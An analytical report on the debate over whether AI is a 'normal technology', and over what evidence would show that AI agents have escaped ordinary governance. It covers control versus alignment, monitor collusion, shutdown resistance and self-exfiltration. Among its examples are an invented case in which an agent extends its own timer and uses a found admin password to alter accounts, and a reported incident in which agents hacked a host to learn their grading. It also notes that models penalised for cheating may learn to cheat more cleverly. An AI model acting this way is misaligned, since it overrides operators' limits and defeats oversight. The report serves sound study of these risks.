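# What evidence would show that AI agents have escaped ordinary technology governance: the normal-technology authors and their critics

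## The normal-technology view, its critics and the threshold in dispute

The normal-technology view holds that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, of the same order as electricity or the internet, and that people can keep control of it without drastic intervention. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They offered it as an alternative to the idea, common among both optimists and pessimists, that AI resembles a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent (far more capable than humans at nearly everything).

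The normal-technology view is hardest to apply to agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other programs. Unlike a word processor, an agent with a command line might look for a way around an IT department's restrictions. Ordinary technology governance is the usual means of keeping a technology in check: company safeguards, liability, standards, regulation, insurance and gradual adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think these means, with improvements, will be enough for AI. Their critics think agents are unlike the earlier technologies these means have governed, and the two sides disagree about what evidence would show that.

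### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor use the sentence "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool, not a humanlike intelligence. They predict that people and organisations will keep control of AI for the foreseeable future, even when it is far more advanced than today, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. They present this prediction as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also argue that people should stay in charge of AI, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

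A reader can accept one of these and reject another. The LessWrong post *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but allows that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their position as being as much a prescription as a prediction. That makes it awkward to test, because no observation can refute the advice to remain in control of AI, though one could show that nobody is able to follow it.

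The word "normal" has misled people. In the guide, the authors say that unforeseen social effects are typical of powerful technologies. Their examples, which surprised most observers, are AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users' mental health. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview that the transformation may be on the scale of electricity, but he expects it to take decades, not months or years.

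The normal-technology view rests on the claim that a long causal chain connects an increase in what AI can do to any effect on society. "AI as Normal Technology" holds that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. If so, people can intervene at every link in the chain.

### From invention to diffusion

The chain has four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products that businesses and consumers can use. Adoption is the decision to use a product. Diffusion is the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work to use a technology, rather than just having access to it. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the essay, highlights its central point about diffusion, that it goes no faster than people and their institutions change.

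Electricity shows how much time can pass between the stages. Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and within about two years electric motors were driving factory machinery. Yet by 1900 electricity supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories, according to *Let's not wait 50 years* (2017), an article in the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation that draws on the writer Tim Harford. The design of factory buildings was a large part of the reason. Digital Tonto's *It Takes a Lot More Than a Big Idea* describes factories of several storeys built around one massive steam engine, which turned a single shaft that drove the machines through belts. An owner could not tear all that down just because electricity was available. By 1910 almost any business that wanted electric power could buy it, but buying it was easier than rebuilding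 a factory to use it.

Economic historians disagree about whether institutions caused the delay. Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, traced the long lags in urban transit, printing and paper making in the United States between 1880 and 1930 to the technical difficulty of applying motors to particular jobs. Once engineers had found a workable solution, electrification generally went quickly. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, calls the move from steam to electric drive "perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use". If habits and institutions set the pace of diffusion, better AI will not change it much, but if the obstacles are unsolved technical problems, AI that helps to solve them could spread faster. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the pace to habits and institutions, and argue that greater capability will not remove the barriers to diffusion.

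In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan applies the stages to AI and gives each one an example, a way to measure it and something that holds it back. He divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, which correspond roughly to the last two rows here.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
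| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool improves people's work | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, which now shares the essay's title, Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate the gap between capability and reliability with an imagined travel program that books the correct destination nine times in ten. The program is capable of booking the right trip, but it would fail as a product because it is too unreliable.

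The authors also warn against mistaking access for use. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight. But almost a year after "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day, according to the guide. Narayanan's slides cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, alongside an estimate that such use takes up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures date from 2025 or before and describe an early stage of adoption.

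These limits matter for governance because at each stage somebody has to decide whether to go ahead, and can refuse, delay or set conditions. In the authors' example, a doctor who wants to hand a diagnosis to a chatbot faces malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation, all of which existed before chatbots. Slow diffusion gives such institutions time to see what goes wrong and respond. The authors think this would hold even under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, because the limits lie outside the AI system and a better technical design does not remove them.

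### Two halves that stand apart

The argument so far concerns the economy. The safety argument is separate. The guide states that the two sets of arguments do not overlap much, and that a person can coherently accept one and reject or suspend judgement on the other. The two sets share a few premises, chiefly that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it.

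The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's effects on the labour market have so far looked like those of a normal general-purpose technology, but he rejects the reassurance about risk, citing cyberattacks and biological weapons. The guide allows this combination of views. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they conceded that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. For misuse, they therefore rely on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, society's capacity to absorb shocks and adapt to them.

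They made the concession about human attackers, but it also applies to agents. An agent that acts against the person running it needs access to a few tools and a network connection. It doesn't need hospitals to redesign their wards or legislatures to amend their laws. Slow diffusion may usefully limit how many agents have access to important systems, but it cannot stop the agents that already have it. Average economic growth and low unemployment are therefore very weak evidence about whether agents are escaping governance, and the normal-technology view's claims about safety need a separate argument.

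Kapoor and Narayanan prefer control to alignment. Alignment means changing an AI system so that it is less inclined to do harm, while control means placing safeguards around the system that limit the harm it can do even if it is not aligned. Their preference rests on a distinction between capability, which is a system's capacity to carry out specified tasks, and power, which is its ability to change its environment. They expect capability to rise indefinitely, but believe people can still limit a system's power because it depends on what they connect the system to.

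Their methods come mostly from older branches of engineering. An operator can give an agent only the access its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a preset limit. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones. The authors do not want a person to approve every action, because the approver soon starts approving actions without checking them or loses business to a less careful competitor. They claim in the guide that all this does not seem particularly hard. In the essay, however, they say that control is much easier if AI systems turn out not to be meaningfully more capable than people using AI.

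### The rival view

The critics doubt that people can limit a capable agent's power for long. They argue that training may leave an agent with goals of its own, which would give it reasons to get around any obstacle, including its operator. An article in American Affairs reports that proponents of this view also worry that advanced models develop skills their makers did not expect and find difficult to detect. The two standard examples of dangerous behaviour are shutdown resistance, in which a model prevents or delays being switched off, and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to a place its developer does not control. Either could happen on a developer's own computers before any customer had adopted the model, so the critics focus on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that dangerous behaviour becomes visible, and draws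 a response, while it is still far from causing serious harm. This claim may be called the continuity hypothesis.

### What "escape" can mean

In this report, the escape threshold is the point at which the evidence should lead us to conclude that ordinary technology governance no longer contains AI agents. Neither side uses the phrase, but both argue about where such a point lies, and they often misunderstand each other because "escape" covers three separate claims. The ability claim is that an agent can evade its safeguards. The propensity claim is that an agent does so without anyone telling it to or setting it up to. The institutional claim is that the people and bodies responsible fail to notice or correct the evasion.

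An invented case shows how these differ. A freight company sets an agent to match invoices overnight. The agent may read the accounts but not change them, and a timer ends its session after two hours. With a third of the invoices left, the agent, without being asked, finds the timer's settings file and extends the limit, then finds an administrator's password in an old script and uses it to correct entries that do not match. The next morning a clerk sees an alert about the changed entries. The company restores the accounts from a backup, cancels the password and informs the vendor, which moves the timer out of the agent's reach for all its customers. By the summer, the company's insurer is asking every client about stored passwords.

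The agent was able to evade its safeguards and did so unprompted, but the institutions worked. A critic can fairly cite the agent's behavior that night as evidence that agents override the limits people set them, and Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the institutions' response the next morning as evidence for the continuity hypothesis. If the agent had also switched off the alert, the vendor had kept selling it after hearing of forty similar cases, and the accounts were now beyond repair, the institutional claim would hold as well, and the normal-technology view would be in difficulty.

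AI agents would cross the threshold if they did serious harm faster than institutions could correct it, or if they defeated attempts to correct it. A slow institutional response would not be enough, because governance often fails with ordinary technologies too. Narayanan told Mounk that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with the effects of social media, which is a normal technology by anyone's account.

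Evidence on these claims comes from three kinds of event. A contrived evaluation is a test in an artificial setting built to reveal whether a model can or will do something harmful. A near-miss is an event in which safeguards failed but no serious harm followed. A deployment incident is an unauthorised or harmful act by an agent that customers or staff were using for ordinary work. These kinds can overlap, and the freight company's night was both a near-miss and a deployment incident. A contrived evaluation can reveal a great deal about ability and something about propensity, but it seldom involves the insurers, courts and customers whose response the institutional claim is about.

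An event's likelihood ratio measures how strongly it favours one view over another. Here, it is the probability of the event if the critics are right divided by its probability if the normal-technology view is right. A ratio of ten would strongly favour the critics. If a night like the freight company's is about equally probable under both views, the ratio is close to one, and the event gives people on either side little reason to change their view.

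## What the normal-technology authors say would count against them

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had aimed to make predictions that would show whether AI was turning out to be a normal technology. They never gathered these predictions in one place. Some are in the essay, others are in the guide that followed it (one in a footnote), and Narayanan gave another in a published conversation. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company during an evaluation, Narayanan and Kapoor named some mistakes and added another test.

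Some of these conditions concern the thesis's economic claim, that AI will diffuse slowly, and others concern its safety claim, that AI can be controlled without alignment. The rest concern the premise both claims share, that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not sort their statements this way, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Date | Condition or remark | What it tests |
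|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events | The shared premise |
| April 2025 | Nor will it do so at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest" | The shared premise, and indirectly safety |
| 2025 | A general-purpose personal assistant that worked well by 2026 would be a big shift | The economic half |
| September 2025 | "A new breakthrough announced tomorrow" should not make anyone more sceptical of their views | The economic half |
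| September 2025 | They are more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement | The whole thesis |
| September 2025 | Agents that cross certain capability thresholds will "more acutely stress our theses" | Both halves |
| September 2026 | Whether public reaction to incidents changes how AI companies behave | The safety half |

### Forecasting and persuasion

Computers beat people at chess because they can search through far more positions. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks benefit as much from computation, and they chose forecasting and persuasion as two tasks by which to judge the claim. In both, they compare AI with trained humans, particularly those who work in teams and use simple automated tools.

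They argue that trained people already forecast with close to the irreducible error, the part of a forecast's error that no skill can remove. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) and averages the result over many forecasts. If every event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% every time and scores 0.09 when an event happens and 0.49 when it does not, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% every time averages 0.22, so even a perfect AI could improve on that forecaster by only 0.01.

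*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that this floor can move. Better polling, for instance, makes better forecasts possible. But nobody can observe the floor directly, so a long plateau in human performance may reflect only human limits. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic gives the example of protein structure prediction, where people had plateaued at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

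The same critic believes events are already falsifying both predictions. On forecasting, the critic cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median public forecaster but still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional records, by about 20%. The institute's linear extrapolation has models matching superforecasters by mid-2027. Neither the current figures nor a tie in 2027 would contradict the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor say only that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans. The extrapolation cannot show whether the models' progress will flatten out near the level of the best human teams, as it should if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the irreducible error, or continue past it, as it should if the critic is right.

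An AI system that wins an open forecasting tournament such as the Metaculus Cup has passed a harder test than beating the median member of the public. To meet the prediction's wording, it would have to beat trained teams using their tools, on largely geopolitical questions, by a margin too wide to be luck.

The comparison is also difficult because the human forecasters have tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect advances in AI to improve those tools, and so to improve both sides. The critic objects to similar reasoning elsewhere in their essay, where they deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. If people are credited with whatever AI helps them do, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people, and the claim is true by definition.

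Chess suggests a way to avoid this problem. The former world champion Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. According to the critic, the person had become useless by about 2013. Researchers could run an equivalent test for forecasting by giving an AI's forecasts to a trained team and checking whether the team improves them. If it does not, the humans are no longer contributing, whatever tools they have.

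The evidence against the persuasion prediction is stronger. The critic relies mainly on a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the person, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. This result doesn't contradict the prediction as worded, because the prediction is about getting people to act against their own interest. The critic also cites deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those cases involve terrible harm to the person, but they include no comparison with what a trained human could have done.

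Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, come much closer. They found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Both groups are trained humans, and donating is an action, not just an opinion. But a donation may not go against the donor's self-interest. It leaves the donor poorer, but most donors would not say they had been talked into harming themselves. An experiment in which people gave up a password or fell for a fraud would be a cleaner test. The normal-technology authors could also point out that they had in mind teams of humans with tools. Even so, the result removes most of the reason to believe their prediction.

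If both predictions failed, it would show that Narayanan and Kapoor had misjudged how far AI can exceed human ability, which would weaken one of their reasons for dismissing superintelligence. It would not show that people cannot control agents. Persuasion bears more directly on safety, because the safeguards they favour rely on people to monitor agents and halt them. An agent that can out-argue any trained human might be able to talk those people out of doing so.

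### Recursive self-improvement

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor said so little about recursive self-improvement (RSI). They answered in the guide that the external limits on AI would hold even with RSI. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved".

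The authors can consistently expect their view to hold and still think that recursive self-improvement would make it more likely to be wrong. But they do not say how much more likely, or what would count as achieving recursive self-improvement. Their related claim in September 2025 that the AI community was "nowhere close" to it is easier to check.

Anthropic (2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported that a human had to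 step in on more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Neither company has shown that it has achieved recursive self-improvement, which requires each generation of AI to speed up the next. Anthropic could hand a quarter of its research to Claude and still take just as long to build the next model, if the remaining three quarters still took as long as before. Both companies also measured their own progress, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to reconcile with "nowhere close".

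Narayanan and Kapoor published their own evidence in August 2026 in a post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. It draws on two case studies from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

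This fits an account of knowledge work Narayanan gave in his interview with Mounk. He divides such work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering a result for which somebody is accountable, and he says AI is compressing only the second part. On that account, agents can take over a large share of a laboratory's work while people remain the bottleneck on deciding what is worth doing. One strength of the case studies is that outside experts judged the results. But there were only two, and they show what one generation of models could not do, which is weak evidence about the next generation.

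The condition in the footnote may soon matter much more. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, predicts much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. Paul Christiano used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor will have to say whether their condition has been met, and they currently have no agreed measure for deciding this.

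### Breakthroughs, thresholds and a working assistant

Interest in the normal-technology essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found the model disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They predict slow change because institutions take time to adapt, not because they expect AI to stop improving.

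This position is consistent for the economic half. It means that high benchmark scores, which critics often cite, do not count against the prediction of slow diffusion unless organisations also start to change faster. The authors accept, however, that capability could matter at certain points. They run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating agents, and in the guide they described plans to make it an early warning system for when agents cross thresholds that could transform a field. They think crossing a threshold is necessary for such an impact, but not always sufficient. Once agents cross one, the non-technological barriers to both benefits and risks come under more strain, and we can see whether those barriers hold.

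Four months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had subtitled another essay "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts", according to the index of their essays. The two positions are compatible as long as the barriers remain after agents cross a threshold. If agents crossed one in accountancy, for example, and firms reorganised around them within a year, the earlier essay would be wrong. However, the guide does not specify any thresholds, so the condition describes a kind of evidence the authors would take seriously, but we cannot yet tell when we have it.

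Narayanan was more specific in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. They discussed his idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. For example, a travel-booking agent has to fail on real bookings before its makers can fix it, and travellers may not want to be test subjects. Narayanan said the most convincing evidence against him would be a developer building a real-world skill wholly or mostly in the laboratory. His examples included wedding planning and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

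Cotra then asked Narayanan about a personal assistant that could send emails and book flights, and worked well enough in 2025 or 2026 for him to want to use it. Narayanan agreed that this would be a big shift, because developers would have had to overcome about half a dozen barriers within a year or two. These include unreliability, cost, and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an agent that reads it. If developers overcame these barriers for even one application, he would significantly change his assessment.

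This is the easiest to use of the authors' conditions on the economic half, because it specifies a task, a period and a standard. It is also demanding, since an assistant that wrote excellent emails but booked the wrong flight once a month would not meet it. In February 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, with Stephan Rabanser, were still publishing research on the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably, which suggests they did not think developers had closed it.

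### What they changed in September 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. By September other incidents had come to light, and Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed what they had written about safety and named three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are building and evaluating models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI capabilities are, so they underestimated how quickly agents could improve in a field such as cybersecurity.

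The mistake about development and evaluation affects the core of the thesis. A year earlier, in a one-paragraph summary of their argument in the guide, the authors had written that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, "not when it is developed". They could reply that a developer who runs an agent with a route to the internet has in effect deployed it. That reply would keep the claim true but somewhat weaken the argument built on it. The authors are reassured by the many points at which people can intervene between a new capability and its effects on society. An agent in a developer's own evaluation has not yet reached most of those points, such as when a hospital board, insurer or customer can reject it.

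Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original essay that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to make business sense. *AI is Not Normal Technology* warned in reply that companies in a race have a reason to accept errors if doing so makes them faster, even when they care about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor still think that companies can control their agents, and they say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But their 2025 argument relied on companies to use such methods, which give no protection when companies know about them but don't use them.

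AI capabilities are uneven, which weakens the normal-technology authors' advice to ignore breakthroughs. They based that advice on how slowly organisations change, but an agent that becomes much better at breaking into computers can do damage without any organisation changing. A leap in that one skill ought therefore to worry people who hold the normal-technology view, and the authors seem to agree. They now describe cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously, and they think widespread attacks of this kind might soon be possible.

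They have also changed their view of control, which is not among the three mistakes. In 2025 they did not think control was particularly hard. They now call it an unsolved problem, and say that people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment in research, usable tools and changes to how companies run themselves. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up. This position is more believable than the earlier one but harder to refute, because if control fails, its defenders can always say that companies did not invest enough.

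### The continuity hypothesis

The authors say that many of their distinctive claims have held up, including the continuity hypothesis. It combines a claim about how early dangerous behaviour becomes visible with a claim about whether people then respond.

The argument rests on the original essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor stressed the continuity between AI's past and future, including the role of institutions, and rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly leaps far ahead of people. If agents acquire dangerous skills gradually, they should go through a period of attempting harmful things and doing them badly. An agent that can barely break into a server will probably leave traces that a better one would have erased, and the agent's owner can use that period to tighten the safeguards.

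The authors see the incidents of 2026 as an example of this. The agents' behaviour was discovered and widely publicised when it had done comparatively little harm and the agents were still bad at hiding it. The public still reacted fiercely, and the authors credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies.

Known incidents are weak evidence for the claim about visibility, since an incident becomes known only when somebody notices it. If agents had successfully hidden other incidents, the public record would look the same. To test the claim, an investigator would need to search old logs for behaviour that nobody spotted at the time, then measure how long it went unnoticed and how serious it was. A short delay and trivial harm would support the hypothesis.

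The authors' admission about uneven capabilities also weakens the hypothesis, which depends on agents going through a clumsy stage long enough for people to react. If agents can improve at hacking faster than the authors expected, they may be clumsy at it only briefly, even while they stay clumsy at nearly everything else.

Christiano interprets the Hugging Face incident very differently. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. He also says that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If that is common, a developer's response to visible misbehaviour could make the next case harder to see, and the two claims in the continuity hypothesis would work against each other.

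Both readings treat the incident as a dangerous pattern of behaviour at an early stage, and people on either side could have expected something like it. They disagree about what comes next. The normal-technology authors say it remains an open question whether the reaction will lead to meaningful changes in how companies behave, and they treat the answer as a new test of how useful their framework is. They do not say what would count as a meaningful change or how long companies have to make it.

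### Why slow diffusion cannot confirm the safety half

Software engineering is the authors' best evidence for the economic half. Narayanan told Mounk that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. He considers this enough to reject the idea that AI will replace engineers once it can write all their code. If he is right, and the same thing happens in law, medicine and accountancy over the next twenty years, the economic half would be strongly supported, but we would still know almost nothing new about whether agents stay within the limits people set for them.

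The obstacles to diffusion would exist whether or not agents had escaped ordinary governance. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander replies to the essay and disputes six of its theses. The first is that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, and the fourth is that control without alignment is enough to mitigate the risk. Someone could show that the first was true without showing whether the fourth was.

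Slow diffusion could even be a bad sign, because sensible companies would hold back from using agents that often deleted files or ignored instructions. The safety implications of slow adoption therefore depend on its cause. It is a reason to worry about control if a company is holding back because its last agent went beyond its permissions, but not if it is waiting to train its staff.

The 2026 revision also brings out a tension between the two halves of the argument. The authors now want developers to turn research on control into usable tools, and companies to reorganise so that staff actually use them. These steps closely resemble the stages that, in their account, any technology must go through before it has much effect. Organisations that are slow to adopt profitable tools may be even slower to adopt safeguards that cost them money. Regulation or legal liability could speed this up,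 and the authors call for AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. But the more the evidence supports the economic half, the less reason there is to assume that good control methods will spread quickly by themselves.

### A thesis that is "almost tautological"

Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in the guide that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and they called it "a very weak claim". They say only that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The obvious objection is that almost no evidence could count against a claim this weak.

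The history of technology gives the objection some force. Thompson lists things that Narayanan and Kapoor say are normal for a new technology, including financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a period of chaos over safety before regulation catches up. If chaos over safety is normal, a defender can call each new incident normal too. Their policy advice is even harder to refute. A favourable review in Jotwell, a site on which legal scholars recommend each other's work, takes them to mean that even if superintelligence does one day pose existential risks, anything we do now to prepare will prove misdirected. On that reading, the arrival of superintelligence would not show that the advice had been mistaken.

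Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the thesis is worth stating because other people reject it. Those who expect superintelligence soon hold a contradictory view of how AI will affect the world, and that view looks just as tautological to them. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that they could be badly mistaken. Because their claims are closely connected, they think they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong".

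Informed people deny the thesis, which answers the charge that it is empty but does not identify an observation that would settle the disagreement. The normal-technology authors blame poor measurement for part of this difficulty. The two camps cannot agree even on how fast people are adopting AI today, and each becomes more certain of its own interpretation as more data arrives. The authors would rather improve measurement of the present than argue over scenarios for 2035.

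Their record since then partly answers the objection. After the incidents of 2026, they said publicly that they had got important things wrong, which people defending a tautology have no need to do. But they revised their assumptions about companies and capabilities while keeping the framework, and their list of mistakes doesn't show how many more such revisions they could make and still keep it. The test they have set could answer the objection better if it were more specific. For example, they might name the safeguards that would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and give a date by which they expect every leading developer to have them in place.

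## What the critics say would count, for and against them

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in the summer of 2025, a few months after the group published *AI 2027*. They expect AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. They think the models that come out of it will be so capable that the essay's arguments about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. But they also answer the essay point by point, and dispute six claims they find in it:

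1. Advanced AI will diffuse slowly.
2. Strict speed limits hold back AI progress.
3. Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
4. Control is enough to mitigate the risk, without alignment.
5. Policymakers can set some risks apart as "speculative" and give them low priority.
6. Nobody should prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

Two of the claims matter most for whether agents could escape ordinary governance. The first is that control is enough, which would mean people can live safely with agents whose aims they do not know. The second is that catastrophic misalignment is too speculative to plan for, which would mean governments can reasonably wait for more evidence before they do anything burdensome.

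### Control against a much stronger opponent

Alexander and his colleagues call control invaluable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. In the *AI 2027* scenario, even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. They also grant that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and showed little agency. Their case against relying on it has three premises.

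The critics start from the premise that AI will go well beyond human level. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI will take over AI research gradually, with no single moment at which it begins to improve itself. Alexander and his colleagues agree that there will be no sudden jump, but point out that an exponential curve is continuous too. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. This is a fair objection to taking comfort from the word "gradual", because continuous progress could still be fast enough to leave institutions too little time to react.

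The next premise is that ordinary computer security works only because its users can rely on some simplifying assumptions. They can assume that certain parts of the system, such as a spam filter, are not working against them, that their attackers spend less on attacking them than a hostile government would, and that those attackers cannot overturn the legal order that forbids hacking. The critics borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all adversaries into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. In the joke, a good password will probably stop not-Mossad, but nothing will stop Mossad.

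The joke is partly misdirected, because it answers a passage on phishing in which Narayanan and Kapoor were discussing human criminals who misuse a model. They argued that a model cannot judge whether a request serves a crime unless it knows a great deal about the person asking, and that giving it this knowledge creates new security risks. They therefore prefer to put defences where the attack arrives, in email filters and browsers. This argument is sensible for misuse, but it has little bearing on an agent with hostile aims of its own. For such an agent, they rely on limited permissions, auditing and monitoring, and the critics need to show that these would fail as well.

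The critics' final premise is that a hostile superintelligence would violate every one of the simplifying assumptions, so defending against it would be more like espionage than cybersecurity. An intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry that an employee is a spy, and alignment is the equivalent of making sure the employee is loyal.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the defenders will have AI too, and that simpler, more reliable systems can watch the more capable ones. Ajeya Cotra doubted this in conversation with Narayanan. She said that if AI systems are misaligned in the same way and are collectively powerful enough, they may coordinate against the people relying on them. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, China and the United States set misaligned AIs to defend against each other, and the two AIs make a deal. Alexander and his colleagues concede in a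 footnote that defence might still work if only some of the AIs were misaligned.

Researchers could test this premise on present systems by having one model monitor another, giving both something to gain by colluding, and counting how often the monitor reports the other. Frequent failures to report would support the critics. If monitors kept reporting as both models became more capable, that would be a good reason to trust the normal-technology approach, although a superhuman pair might still behave differently.

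The critics concede that control should still work on near-human AI, so a failure of control today does not confirm that it breaks down against superhuman systems. The company may have applied it badly, as Narayanan and Kapoor say OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. If it did not, control has begun to fail earlier than the critics expected, which would be worse news for both sides.

### Risks too speculative to act on

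Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They define a speculative risk as one whose true probability might be zero, and where more research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They don't count nuclear war as speculative in this sense, because its uncertainty comes from events nobody can foresee, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

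They also reject the usual way of weighing such risks, which values a 10% chance of an outcome with value *U* at 0.1 × *U*. The calculation needs a probability with some basis. An insurer can estimate one from past car accidents, and a poker player can work one out from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record or rules, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

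The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of the chance of nuclear war are no better than those for an AI catastrophe. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, while another quarter put it above 40%. In a separate exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. Someone who knew the whole future would give each event a probability of either 0% or 100%. There is also no exact model of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to address, such as the erosion of social trust.

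These objections seriously weaken the definition, but they do less harm to the policy Narayanan and Kapoor base on it, because that policy also depends on the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan told Cotra that governments that tried to do so would quickly lose legitimacy. He cited SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he considered relatively weak but that still provoked a powerful coalition against it. A government that accepted everything the critics say about nuclear war could still face this problem.

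The critics also object that ignoring speculative risks leads to disaster, even if one can define them. They recall a post by the economist Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020, which divided opinion about Covid into two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated from how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan, while "base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world does not usually change so quickly. Alexander and his colleagues admit that they could have chosen a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. They ask only that people act on their best guess and not treat deep uncertainty as safety.

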